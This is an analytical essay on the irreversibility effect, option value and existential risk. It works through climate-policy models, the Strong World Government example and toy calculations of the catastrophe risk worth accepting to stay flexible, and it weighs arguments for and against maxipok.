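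In 1980, Larry Epstein showed how to tell whether learning raises or lowers the best first-period choice. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates his condition. Let J(x₁, ξ) be the most the chooser can expect to get in the second period, where x₁ is how much she did in the first period and ξ represents the probabilities she holds when she chooses again. The slope of J with respect to x₁ is the rate at which J changes as x₁ increases. Better information never raises the best x₁ if this slope is a concave function of ξ, and never lowers it if the slope is convex.

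Better information spreads out the beliefs she may end up with. Without any news she would keep her present probabilities, but a good test will move them far in one direction or the other, though on average they stay the same. If the value of a little more x₁ is a concave function of her beliefs, spreading them out lowers its average, so she should do less of x₁. If the function is convex, the average rises.

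This condition depends on the shape of J and not on irreversibility, so learning can favour the choice that leaves fewer options open. Epstein's example is a person who divides her wealth between spending and saving over three periods. Her first-period savings earn a known return. The return on second-period savings is uncertain, but she will learn something about it before she decides how much to save then. Saving more at the start would leave her more wealth to divide once she has learned, yet the prospect of learning can lead her to save less.

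Whether she saves more depends on how willing she is to consume more in one period than in another. If she is willing, she saves more and uses the extra money when the return turns out to be high. If she strongly prefers steady consumption, she saves less, because learning will improve the second and third periods by helping her divide her money better between them, and she evens things out by spending more now. A generation that expected its descendants to be wiser and richer might likewise take more for itself and leave them fewer options.

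Whether the prospect of better science is a reason to act earlier also depends on preferences. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) considers a good whose consumption may cause damage later. Narain and colleagues report that, in certain models, the prospect of better science is a reason to start preventing the damage earlier if people's prudence, which measures how strongly they save in response to risk, is more than twice their risk aversion. For the most common family of welfare functions, those with constant relative risk aversion, this condition holds only if a 1 percent rise in consumption adds more to welfare when people are rich than when they are poor. Many people would reject that assumption.

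Narain and colleagues think that economists have made too much of these exceptions. They argue that the condition of Gollier and colleagues is sufficient but not necessary, so preventing damage earlier may still be right when the condition fails. They also dispute one of Epstein's examples, in which a firm must choose its machinery before it knows the price of its product. The firm can't change the machinery later but can hire more workers. Learning sometimes leads it to buy more machinery and sometimes less, and Epstein counted this as a failure of the 1974 result. Narain and colleagues reply that the more flexible choice depends on how easily workers can replace machines. If they can do so easily, a small plant leaves the firm with a wider range of possible output, and if they can't, a large plant does. In both cases learning moves the firm towards the wider range.

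They accept that the savings example is a real exception but regard it as a special case. Their simulations suggest that it comes from a strong preference for steady consumption, not from risk aversion. They say the effect still holds if benefits in different periods simply add up, with whatever discounting is appropriate. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a related paper, finds that learning favours flexibility if information is worth more to people who have more flexibility, a condition that is easier to use outside economics. The condition is often met, but a small country that is free to change its alliances, for instance, may gain little from learning which of them was a mistake if its neighbours will decide its fate anyway.

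### Climate policy, where both choices are irreversible

Sunstein used climate policy to show that a simple rule against irreversible acts forbids every option. Economists who work on quasi-option value have tried to calculate which irreversibility matters more, the money spent on cutting emissions or the lasting damage from not cutting them. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) treats the money as a sunk cost, which is a reason to wait, and the avoided damage as a "sunk benefit", which is a reason to act before the case is conclusive.

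In the basic version of Pindyck's model, a government can pay a sunk cost once to end emissions of a pollutant that builds up over time. The harm per unit of pollution drifts unpredictably. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government would adopt the policy as soon as the expected harm from further emissions equalled the cost of ending them. Pindyck finds that it should wait until the harm is γ/(γ − 1) times that level, where γ is greater than 1 and falls as uncertainty grows. If γ is 2, the harm has to reach twice the ordinary threshold. In this version, the sunk cost outweighs the lasting pollution, and more uncertainty justifies a longer delay.

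Charles Kolstad had reached a less definite result with a model in which pollution never disappears. If cutting emissions involves no sunk cost, the faster people learn, the less they should emit at the start, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry would predict. If some of the cost is sunk, the effect could go either way. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes a tension between emitting less, in case the damage proves permanent, and investing less in pollution control, in case the equipment proves useless.

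Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, object to economists who had used the 1974 result to argue that the prospect of better climate science is a reason to cut emissions more now. They show that even the simplest model of global warming fails the conditions of Epstein's theorem, so the theorem cannot establish whether that prospect justifies larger or smaller cuts. In a working-paper version, they added uncertainty and learning to an existing numerical model of the climate and economy. For most parameter values, the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions less now.

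That result is possible even though emissions are hard to reverse, because people who have emitted too much can usually make up for it by emitting less later. The irreversibility matters only if they would one day want to remove gases faster than the atmosphere sheds them, and would pay a great deal to do so. They might if there is a threshold beyond which an ice sheet collapses. Using a model of the whole economy, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) finds that the build-up of gases made no significant difference and that sunk abatement costs made a small one. Other modellers have found that the build-up matters more, so the answer seems to depend on how each model treats catastrophic damage and how quickly people can change course.

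These models mostly assume that people learn at the same rate whatever they do. Fisher and Hanemann stated that assumption openly, and it is reasonable for a wild plant, because botanists can study the plant while the land lies untouched. It is less reasonable for the climate. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* (2014) argues that even people who doubt that humans cause warming should support lower emissions, because the climate's response would show whether they were right. Higher emissions would also be informative, but the paper considers that experiment worse because nobody could undo it. When people can learn only by trying something, they learn nothing by waiting, and the best choice may be a trial that they can stop.

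A temporary policy can serve as such a trial. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves people freer to respond to what they learn. A treaty that lapses unless its signatories renew it has the same advantage. But a temporary measure has to achieve much of what the permanent one would, and this is often difficult. A company that expects a carbon tax to end in five years has little reason to build a plant that will take thirty years to pay for itself, and a government that expects an arms treaty to lapse may prepare for its end while it is still in force.

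## How much added catastrophe risk flexibility is worth

Fisher and Hanemann could state the value of waiting in dollars because the crop they studied had a market. When the choice concerns humanity's whole future, risk is a more natural unit, since people accept extra risk when they refuse a safe but permanent arrangement. The break-even risk is the largest added probability of catastrophe at which staying flexible is still as good in expectation as committing now. Staying flexible is better only if the actual added risk is lower.

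### The Strong World Government case

In their bioweapons example in *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi suppose that forming a strong world government would reduce the risk of terrorists causing human extinction this century from 1 percent to 0. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilization 5 percent less valuable at all future times. The figures are illustrative, and Forethought's summary introduces the loss as "say, 5%".

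Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. If a future after catastrophe is worth nothing, then any course of action is worth P × K. Write P₁ and K₁ for the world with the new government, and P₀ and K₀ for the world without it. The difference between the two courses is

P₁K₁ − P₀K₀ = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

Subtracting and adding P₁K₀ gives the right-hand side. MacAskill and Assadi call (P₁ − P₀)K₀ the existential impact, the part of an action's value that comes from changing the chance of avoiding catastrophe. They call P₁(K₁ − K₀) the trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if humanity avoids catastrophe.

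If the future without the new government is worth 1, then K₀ is 1 and K₁ is 0.95. P₀ is 0.99 and P₁ is 1. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, so the world is worse off with the government, even though it is safer.

A follower of maxipok accepts the government anyway, because she considers only the +0.01, and so does a survival maximizer.

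How we split the difference between the two impacts depends slightly on how we write the formula. We could also write the difference as (P₁ − P₀)K₁ + P₀(K₁ − K₀), which gives +0.0095 and −0.0495. The total is the same, and the parts differ only because the government changes both factors at once. This hardly matters when the changes are small, but when an action greatly changes both the chance of survival and the quality of the future, there is no single correct way to split the difference.

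To find the break-even risk, let r be the extinction risk without the government. Refusing it is then worth 1 − r and accepting it is worth 0.95, so the two are equal when r is 5 percent. The governments should refuse as long as the risk is below that, and the risk in the example is only a fifth as large. When committing removes the risk entirely, the general formula is

break-even risk = 1 − (value of committing ÷ value of staying flexible, if no catastrophe occurs).

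If the permanent arrangement would leave some risk in place, the break-even figure is a little lower. With a 10 percent risk that nothing can remove, for example, it would be 4.5 percentage points instead of 5.

### Why a longer future does not change the answer

The break-even risk does not depend on how long humanity's future is, because a permanent loss grows with the future's length just as the loss from extinction does. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* draws the future as a curve of humanity's value over time, with the area under the curve as its total value. The world government lowers the whole curve by 5 percent and so removes 5 percent of the area, while a 1 percent risk of early extinction removes, on average, 1 percent. The break-even risk is therefore 5 percent whether humanity would otherwise last a thousand years or a billion.

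The picture depends on Ord's stated assumption that value is separable across time, meaning that we can assign value to particular times and add it up. This rules out some theories, such as one on which each addition to the total welfare of everyone who will ever live matters less than the one before. For example, someone who valued the future by the square root of its total would consider a future with 95 percent of the total to be worth 97.5 percent as much, and would accept only about 2.5 percent of added risk to avoid the government. Ord also says that his framework doesn't cover parts of morality that have nothing to do with value, such as personal freedoms or unbreakable rules, so it doesn't help someone who thinks that present governments have no right to make the trade.

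The 5 percent break-even risk also depends on the assumption that the future after human extinction would be worth nothing. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) argues that if a pandemic killed every human but left other species intact, some other animal would more likely than not develop a civilization in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth became uninhabitable. If we expected that successor's future to be worth half as much as ours, extinction would lose half as much value, and the break-even risk would double to 10 percent.

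"5 percent worse" can also mean different things. In the original case, it means losing 5 percent of whatever the future would have been worth. It could instead mean losing 5 percentage points on Forethought's scale for the expected quality of a surviving future, where 1 is about the best we could feasibly achieve. Forethought's illustrative figures are an 80 percent chance of survival this century and an expected quality of 10 percent, and the value of the future is roughly the product of the two. Raising quality by one percentage point then adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, while raising the chance of survival by one point adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, one-eighth as much. A world government that lowered quality by 5 points, from 10 percent to 5 percent, would destroy half the value of the future, and the break-even risk would be 50 percent.

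Forethought adds that the worlds in which a safety measure saves us may be worse than average. In its example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and an expected quality of 19 percent, or badly run, with a 38 percent risk and a quality of 1 percent. If a catastrophe would have happened without the measure, there is a 95 percent chance that the world is badly run. The futures the measure saves then have an expected quality of 1.9 percent, compared with 10 percent overall. On these numbers, a percentage point of survival is worth about a fifth as much as it seemed, and the added catastrophe risk worth accepting to avoid a world government that made every future 5 percent worse would rise from 5 percent to about 26 percent. But the opposite correlation is also possible, and Forethought acknowledges that the matter is debatable. Badly run societies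 are also less likely to make good use of their freedom to change course, which would reduce the value of keeping it.

### A worse future is different from a fixed one

The Strong World Government case is about how much added catastrophe risk is worth accepting to avoid a lower-quality future. MacAskill and Assadi stipulate that the future under the world government is 5 percent worse, and the governments in the example know this when they decide. Permanence matters only because it makes the loss last. If later generations could abolish the world government once the danger had passed, the loss would last a few centuries at most, and the governments should probably accept it.

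A permanent settlement gives up flexibility even if its founders expect it to be exactly as good as what people would otherwise choose today. The founders may be wrong about which institutions are best, and a society that had stayed open could have found this out and changed them. Counting the settlement's trajectory impact as zero leaves out this loss, so even a tiny reduction in risk would appear to justify it. To estimate the loss, we need to know how likely the founders are to be wrong, how bad a mistake would be, and how likely later people would be to correct it if they could.

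### Pricing the ability to change course

The toy model below is an illustration made up for this report, and its numbers are not estimates.

Suppose a society can permanently lock in its institutions now or leave them open to change. The institutions it would choose now are the right ones with probability 0.6, in which case the future is worth 1. Otherwise they are a mistake, and a future that keeps them is worth 0.2. An open society starts with the same institutions, but if they are a mistake, later people correct them with probability c. Locking in the institutions now removes all risk of catastrophe, while staying open leaves some risk. A future after catastrophe is worth 0.

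Fixing the settlement is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. Staying open, before we count the added risk, is worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × [c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0.2] = 0.68 + 0.32c.

The extra 0.32c is the option value, and all of it is quasi-option value because it comes from learning. The break-even risk is

0.32c ÷ (0.68 + 0.32c).

If c is 0.5, staying open is worth 0.84, and the break-even risk is 0.16 ÷ 0.84, or about 19 percent. If c is 0.1, the break-even risk is 0.032 ÷ 0.712, or about 4.5 percent. If c is 0, later people will never correct anything, so the break-even risk is zero however many options they have. Even if they were certain to correct every mistake, it would be only 32 percent, because the settlement is probably right and a mistaken one is still better than extinction. The 5 percent risk in the Strong World Government case breaks even at a c of about 0.11.

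To correct a mistake, later people have to notice it, want to correct it, and have the power to do so despite opposition from those who benefit from it. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, c, the chance of correction, is about 0.51. If each has a 50 percent chance, c is 0.125 and the added catastrophe risk worth accepting falls to about 5.6 percent. The most important question for this calculation is therefore whether a surviving society would correct its mistakes, which is much harder to answer than how long the future might last.

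### What moves the price

The table shows how the break-even risk responds to four changes, each made separately.

| Change to the model | Break-even risk if c = 0.5 | Break-even risk if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 19% | 4.5% |
| The settlement is right with probability 0.9 | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| An open society has a 10% chance of abandoning the right settlement | 14% | Below zero |
| We value outcomes by their square root | 12% | 2.8% |
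| A mistaken settlement is worth −1 | 67% | 29% |

The added catastrophe risk worth accepting for flexibility falls quickly as confidence in the settlement rises. If the founders are right nine times in ten and a mistake reduces the value of the future to 0.2, later people have fewer mistakes to correct, and fixing the settlement is worth 0.92. The acceptable risk falls by the same amount if the founders are right only 60 percent of the time but a mistake reduces the value of the future only to 0.8, because each mistake does less damage. Founders have a motive to overestimate how likely they are to be right, so an outsider should probably use a lower figure than they would.

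The basic model also assumes that an open society never makes things worse, but a society that can correct mistakes can also abandon good institutions. Suppose that, when the settlement is right, there is a 10 percent chance that an open society will drift to the wrong one and stay there. This lowers expected value by 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.048. If c is 0.1, the gain from correction is only 0.032, so the option to change course has negative value, and the society should stay open only if that made it safer than the fixed one. If c is 0.5, the gain is 0.16 and the option is still worth having, but the added catastrophe risk worth accepting for it falls to about 14 percent.

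We can make this more general. Let p be the probability that the settlement is right and d the probability that an open society drifts away from a right one. Staying open has a positive option value only if

(1 − p) × c > p × d.

How bad a mistake would be doesn't affect this condition, because correction gains exactly what drift loses. With p at 0.6, correction has to be one and a half times as likely as drift, and with p at 0.9, nine times as likely. So to justify staying open, a society that is confident in its institutions needs to think its descendants would be much more likely to correct a bad settlement than to spoil a good one. But if p is below one half, a society may do better by staying open even if its descendants are slightly more likely to spoil a good settlement than to repair a bad one, because it probably doesn't have a good settlement to spoil.

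Taking the square root of each outcome can represent aversion to gambling with the future, or the view that improvements matter less when the future is already good. A mistaken settlement worth 0.2 then counts as about 0.45, while a right one remains at 1 and extinction at 0. Fixing the settlement is worth 0.78 and staying open at c = 0.5 is worth 0.89, so the largest added catastrophe risk that staying open can justify falls from 19 percent to about 12 percent. Aversion to risk therefore favours commitment here. Staying open adds some risk of extinction in return for a better chance of an excellent future instead of a mediocre one, and taking square roots makes the loss from extinction larger relative to that gain.

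This reverses if the worst result of committing is worse than extinction. If a mistaken settlement is worth −1, perhaps because it locks in a great deal of suffering, committing to the settlement is worth only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Staying open with c at 0.1 is worth 0.28, and the added catastrophe risk worth accepting rises from 4.5 percent to about 29 percent. Even a small chance of escape is now valuable because a mistaken settlement is so much worse. If the settlement were only 50 percent likely to be right, committing to it would be worth nothing, and any open society with a positive expected value would be better, however risky it was. A cautious person might therefore favour either course, depending on whether she considers extinction or permanent tyranny the worst case.

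The condition for drift is the same in this version, since an open society can drift into the terrible settlement as well as escape it. Drift would be less serious if the society stayed open afterward, because later people would have another chance to return. It would be more serious if the people who gained control then locked in their own settlement.

### A risk run once and a risk run every century

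Each of these figures is the total probability of catastrophe worth accepting for flexibility. If the danger passes quickly, a society can compare the figure with the risk it faces this century. But a society that keeps its options open may face the extra danger again every century, and the total then grows. If the extra risk is 1 percent per century, the chance of avoiding catastrophe from it for n centuries is 0.99ⁿ. The total risk therefore reaches 19 percent after about 21 centuries and 4.5 percent in under five.

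The Strong World Government case gives a risk for this century only. If terrorists posed the same 1 percent risk in each later century, and only the permanent government could stop them, the total risk would exceed the 5 percent break-even point during the sixth century. Refusing would then be right only if the danger would pass or people would find a less harmful safeguard. Governments could also refuse for one century and then decide again. For a very long future, this is better than accepting at once only if they have more than about a one in five chance during that century of finding a safeguard that does no lasting harm.

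Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* calculates such totals more flexibly, allowing the risk and the value to differ in every period. The expected value of the future is the sum of each period's value multiplied by the probability of having survived until then. An action's persistence, in his terms, is how long it changes the risk. A law that limits computing power for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years. He focuses on actions that reduce risk, but his formula also allows actions that increase it, and he gives the example of one that makes nuclear war more likely by contributing to political instability.

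A decision to keep options open can be an action of this second kind. The table applies four of Muñoz Morán's persistence lengths to an extra risk of 1 percent per century.

| How long the extra risk lasts | Total added risk | Within the 19% price (c = 0.5)? | Within the 4.5% price (c = 0.1)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |
| 50 years | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |
| 500 years | 4.9% | Yes | No |
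| 2,000 years | 18% | Yes | No |
| For ever | Approaches 100% | No | No |

The first rows make openness look easier to justify than it is, because c depends on time. People who stay open for five years have very little chance to discover that their constitution is flawed, let alone to replace it. It makes more sense to ask whether one more century of openness is worth its 1 percent risk. In the toy model, it is at the start if the chance of correcting a mistaken settlement during that century is more than about 2 percent. Suppose that later people have corrected half of the possible mistakes, so that the institutions are now right with probability 0.8. A mistake is then less likely to remain, and a catastrophe would destroy more expected value, so the chance of correcting a remaining mistake has to be above about 5 percent. The case for staying open therefore weakens as people learn, even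 if the risk never increases.

### Permanent openness

A permanent increase in risk is much more costly than these figures may suggest. Thorstad discusses this in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value v, and every century has the same probability r of extinction, after which there is no more value. This r is a hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per period given survival until then. The next century contributes v(1 − r) to the expected value of the future, the one after contributes v(1 − r)², and so on. The sum of the series is

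v(1 − r) ÷ r.

The future is worth 999 centuries if the hazard is 0.1 percent per century, and 499 if it is 0.2 percent. A permanent increase of one in a thousand per century therefore halves the expected value of the future. To make up for this, a permanently open society with the higher hazard would need to be twice as good in each century as a fixed society with the lower one. In the toy model it can be at most 1 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.5, times as good, even if later people correct every mistake. So it should not accept the extra hazard at any value of c.

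The extra hazard a society can accept permanently is roughly a fixed share of the hazard it would face anyway. When c is 0.5, the open society is worth 0.84 per century and the fixed one 0.68, so the open society can accept about 24 percent more hazard. If the fixed society's hazard is 0.1 percent per century, the open society's can be about 0.124 percent at most. When c is 0.1, the limit is about 0.105 percent. The extra hazard allowed shrinks to zero as the fixed society's own hazard approaches zero. Suppose a fixed society could last a billion years, or ten million centuries, which is about how long Ord expects the Earth to remain habitable. An open society with a permanent hazard of 0.1 percent per century would last about a thousand centuries on average, so it would lose almost everything the fixed society could expect to achieve.

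Thorstad also considers futures in which each century is better than the last, because populations grow or lives improve. Added risk destroys a larger share of expected value in these futures. If the value of a century rises in proportion to its distance from today, the future is worth v(1 − r) ÷ r², and doubling the hazard from 0.1 to 0.2 percent destroys about three quarters of the expected value. If it rises with the square of that distance, the same change destroys about seven eighths.

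Thorstad uses these models to make a different argument, that people who think existential risk is very high should value reducing it less, because a civilization that escapes one danger will probably soon succumb to another. With a hazard of 20 percent per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries, and adding one percentage point to this century's risk reduces that value by only a twentieth of a century. With a hazard of 0.2 percent, the same addition reduces it by five centuries. Flexibility is still not much more attractive in the dangerous world, because a permanent 5 percent loss of quality also matters less when the future is short. That loss is about a fifth of a century in the dangerous world and about 25 centuries in the safer one. The break-even point for a one-off risk therefore barely changes, from about 5 percentage points in the safer world to 4 in the dangerous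 one.

High background risk does reduce the value of correction, however, because corrections take time. In the simple model, the share of the expected future that lies more than n centuries ahead is (1 − r)ⁿ. If a correction takes ten centuries and the background risk r is 20 percent per century, only about 11 percent of the expected value is left when it arrives. A 50 percent chance of correction is then worth about as much as a 5 percent chance of immediate correction, and the added catastrophe risk worth accepting for flexibility falls from 19 percent to about 2.5 percent. If the background risk is 0.1 percent per century, 99 percent of the value is left, and the acceptable added risk hardly changes. Flexibility is therefore worth most to a civilization that is already fairly safe or can correct its mistakes quickly.

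### When the extra risk comes to an end

Openness can be affordable for a very long future if it is temporary, or if the open society eventually becomes about as safe as a fixed one. Thorstad analyses a general version of this idea, the "time of perils" hypothesis, under which risk is high for some centuries and then falls to a low level. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries with hazard r, and the hazard afterwards is s, the future is worth

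[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] × v(1 − r) ÷ r + (1 − r)ᴺ × v(1 − s) ÷ s.

The formula averages the value of a future at the dangerous hazard and one at the safe hazard, with the safe one weighted by the probability of surviving the dangerous period. Suppose a fixed society faces a risk of 0.1 percent per century throughout, while an open one faces 1.1 percent for 20 centuries and 0.1 percent afterwards. The fixed society's future is worth 999 centuries at its own quality. The open society's is worth about 819 at its own quality, 18 percent fewer, which is just within the loss that flexibility can justify at c = 0.5. If the dangerous period lasted 100 centuries, the open society's future would be worth about 391 centuries, a loss of 61 percent that no value of c in the basic toy model could justify.

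The length of the dangerous period and the level of risk after it therefore both matter a great deal. Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect risk to fall so far. Many people who think the present is dangerous blame new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. He finds that people who expect growing wisdom to make humanity safer say little about how it would reduce risk so sharply. For example, he argues that a single political actor formed by unifying countries would care more about protecting humanity than the largest countries do now, but at most twenty times as much, since each of them already contains at least 5 percent of the world's population. He thinks the time of perils hypothesis needs a much greater change than that.

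Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by placing civilization under a single entity able to manage existential risks, saying that it depends on questions about AI he cannot address in one paper. But such an entity might closely resemble the strong world government that the open society had refused. An open society that planned to become safe this way would gain time to choose a better settlement, but it should expect to give up much of its flexibility in the end.

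## Why defenders of maxipok deny that there is a trade-off

The Strong World Government case assumes that an arrangement can leave humanity alive but permanently somewhat worse off. Defenders of maxipok can reject that assumption. Some argue that any lock-in bad enough to matter is already an existential catastrophe, so maxipok covers it. Others expect nearly all lasting civilizations to end up about equally good, or doubt that anything short of extinction has permanent effects.

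### Lock-ins that maxipok already counts

Because maxipok counts a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, its followers would refuse a strong world government that removed a 1 percent risk of extinction but had a 10 percent chance of becoming permanently tyrannical. A separate rule for protecting options would change their decision only when losing the options at stake would not be an existential catastrophe.

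In a reply to *Against Maxipok*, collected in the Effective Altruism Forum's *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt finds it plausible that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects that took us away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10 percent as good as it would otherwise have been. This would make them existential catastrophes in their own right. He accepts exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilization that would use its share well and one that would not.

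Cotton-Barratt also complains that MacAskill and Assadi attack a much stronger rule than the one he used to follow. *Beyond Existential Risk* replaces Bostrom's rule of thumb with the precise claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best in its existential impact. For example, an action that achieved 90 percent of the greatest possible impact overall would have to achieve about 88 percent of the greatest possible existential impact. Cotton-Barratt replies that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false, and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might adopt. He thinks the paper mostly proves that better actions exist, and he would want practical guidance for finding them before giving up maxipok.

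This is a fair defence of maxipok as a working rule. Applying maxipok is much easier than estimating how good every possible future would be, and governments that disagree about what a good society looks like can still agree not to destroy the world. But the rule does not help decision-makers who know they are in an exceptional case, such as governments facing a known 5 percent loss.

Small losses also add up. If humanity accepted fourteen permanent arrangements over the centuries, each 5 percent worse than what it replaced, the future would lose more than half its value. The total loss would be an existential catastrophe by Greaves's 50 percent cut-off, although no single step would be. A follower of maxipok could count each step as raising the risk of the whole series, but she would then be weighing small permanent losses. MacAskill and Assadi propose a lower threshold, under which people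 who care about the long term would attend to every event where decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 percent.

### Futures in two clusters

A bolder defence is to deny that 5 percent losses are possible. Bostrom's idea that likely futures divide into very good and very bad ones supports this, though he conceded that existential risk would be a less useful concept if the value of futures varied continuously. MacAskill and Assadi call a precise version of his idea Dichotomy, the claim that, whatever we do, nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to one very high value.

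The words "whatever we do" matter most here because, even if most futures now fall into two clusters, the new government might produce one in between. If Dichotomy is true, it can't, so it could make the future worse only by raising the chance of a nearly worthless one. MacAskill and Assadi accept that Dichotomy would justify maxipok if we can change the probability of ending up in the bad cluster and if differences within a cluster are small compared with the gap between the two. They don't dispute either assumption, but they reject Dichotomy after considering three possible reasons for believing it.

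### Whether survivors converge

Bostrom has remarked that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi take him to mean that a civilization good enough to achieve, say, 1 percent of the possible value would go on to achieve about 90 percent. They compare this to gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough to a planet. On this view, a mildly authoritarian world government would not reduce the value of the long-run future, because its subjects or its rulers would eventually put things right.

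Their main counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the world. Such a ruler might learn what is morally valuable and not care. If he suspected that moral knowledge would change his aims, he could avoid acquiring it. He would have no rivals, so competition would not force him towards any particular kind of society. The outcome would depend mostly on his preferences, which could be almost anything.

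There is an economic argument that even selfish rulers would end up doing good. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is the sum of what she gets from spending on herself and what she gets from spending on moral aims. The more she spends on herself, the less each further unit adds, while each unit spent on moral aims adds about as much as the last. Once she is rich enough, she will spend nearly all further wealth on moral aims, even if she cares about them only slightly. A civilization that owned whole galaxies would be extremely rich, so most of its resources might go towards doing good.

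MacAskill and Assadi answer that some selfish desires can never be fully satisfied, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect star systems as a hobby. Others can be satisfied in one person but not in a group. The richest person in the world may want no more money once she is ahead, but if many people want to be the richest, they will compete without limit. People who spend on moral aims may also have the wrong aims, and might, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to their preferred god.

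Participants in the written debate *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) disagreed about how likely convergence is. OscarD argued that people may come to agree as they become better informed, as cultures grow more alike, and as doing the right thing gets easier. For example, people might condemn factory farming once almost nobody ate meat. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who believes that there are no moral truths independent of our attitudes, expected agreement on little beyond preventing needless suffering when that takes little sacrifice. MacAskill was also sceptical, and asked how likely people are both to reach correct views on everything that matters and to act on them, which requires more than agreement. Tremlett, who organised the debate, wondered whether the world might converge on something bad, because ideologies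 that forbid rivals and seek converts tend to displace tolerant ones.

Convergence also helps the survival-first side only if it happens under every kind of government. If free societies reliably correct their mistakes but locked-in ones don't, that is a reason to accept more risk to stay free. In the toy model used to value the ability to change course, the break-even risk was highest, at 32 percent, when an open society was certain to correct its mistakes. The survival-first side therefore needs locked-in societies to improve as well, and the immortal dictator is a direct challenge to that.

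### Whether value has a low upper limit

Near-best futures might instead be easy to reach because there is a limit to how good a future can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe theories on which an outcome's value depends only on the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, and approaches a ceiling as that total grows. If the ceiling is low, nearly every long-lasting civilization gets close to it.

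Suppose, for example, that f is the function tanh, which starts at 0 and levels off towards 1, and that a free humanity would reach W = 3. Its future then has a value of 0.995. A world government that reduced this wellbeing by 5 percent would lower W to 2.85 and the value to 0.993, a loss of only about 0.17 percent. On this theory, the governments should therefore accept the arrangement to remove a 1 percent risk of extinction.

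Many people find such a ceiling intuitive. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill described a very large and happy population that is free, at peace, and confined to the solar system until the Sun dies. Humanity could in principle reach about 10²² stars, so if value grows in proportion to population, this future captures less than one part in 10²² of what is possible. It would then be better to take a gamble that almost certainly leads to extinction but has a one in 10²² chance of producing an ideal society around every star. MacAskill thought that seemed wild. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, added that a natural extension of expected utility theory to gambles with infinitely many outcomes requires a ceiling.

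The ceiling can't be too high or too low, however. If it were very high, most futures would fall well short of it. If it were so low that we had almost reached it already, humanity's survival would add little value. A theory with a ceiling also makes the value of what we do today depend on how much wellbeing exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilizations. MacAskill and Assadi find this absurd, and point out that it may undo the theory's practical effect. If there are very many other beings in the universe, humanity's whole future is a small addition to the total, and f is almost linear over that range. A 5 percent loss of our wellbeing then removes about 5 percent of the value we could add, and the break-even risk returns to about 5 percent.

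Their strongest objection concerns suffering. They imagine a future in which the solar system's resources support huge numbers of beings in excruciating pain for very long lives. Someone could introduce a technology that would either end civilization painlessly before this begins or make the hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times larger is ten times worse, which they find fairly plausible, the technology is worth introducing only if the chance of a painless end is above 90 percent. More generally, they think we can always make a terrible future worse by enlarging it, so there is no limit to how bad the future can be, even if there is a limit to how good it can be.

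This asymmetry is a problem for Dichotomy, because terrible futures could differ enormously in value, and making them slightly less terrible could do a great deal of good. It is also a problem for survival-first rules. If the best futures are worth about as much as one happy solar system, and the worst could fill 10²² star systems with pain, then even a one in 10²² chance of the worst would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Someone who accepted a ceiling on value without a floor might therefore have to prefer extinction, the opposite of what a follower of maxipok wants.

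### Whether the best futures dwarf the rest

MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be the kind of computer that produces the most pleasure per joule. Perhaps valorium is so much better than anything else that a civilization without it achieves almost nothing compared with the enormously good future of one that makes it. They call this hypothesis "extremity of the best" and define it roughly as the claim that likely uses of resources that do some good, but fall well short of the best, are on average worth less than a thousandth as much as near-best uses.

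The value of a typical future depends on how well future people are likely to use matter. Even if almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, a typical future need not be, just as General Motors can make cars even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car.

Even if only experiences matter, the evidence is mixed on how much better the best possible experiences would be than the best we have now. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. In one survey, over half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But people's sense of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may be similar. MacAskill and Assadi ask whether we would give up ten years as good as the best moments of our lives for a 0.1 percent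 chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. Most people probably wouldn't, which suggests that they do not believe the best possible experience is a thousand times better. However, we did not evolve to be happy, so other kinds of minds might have much better experiences. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

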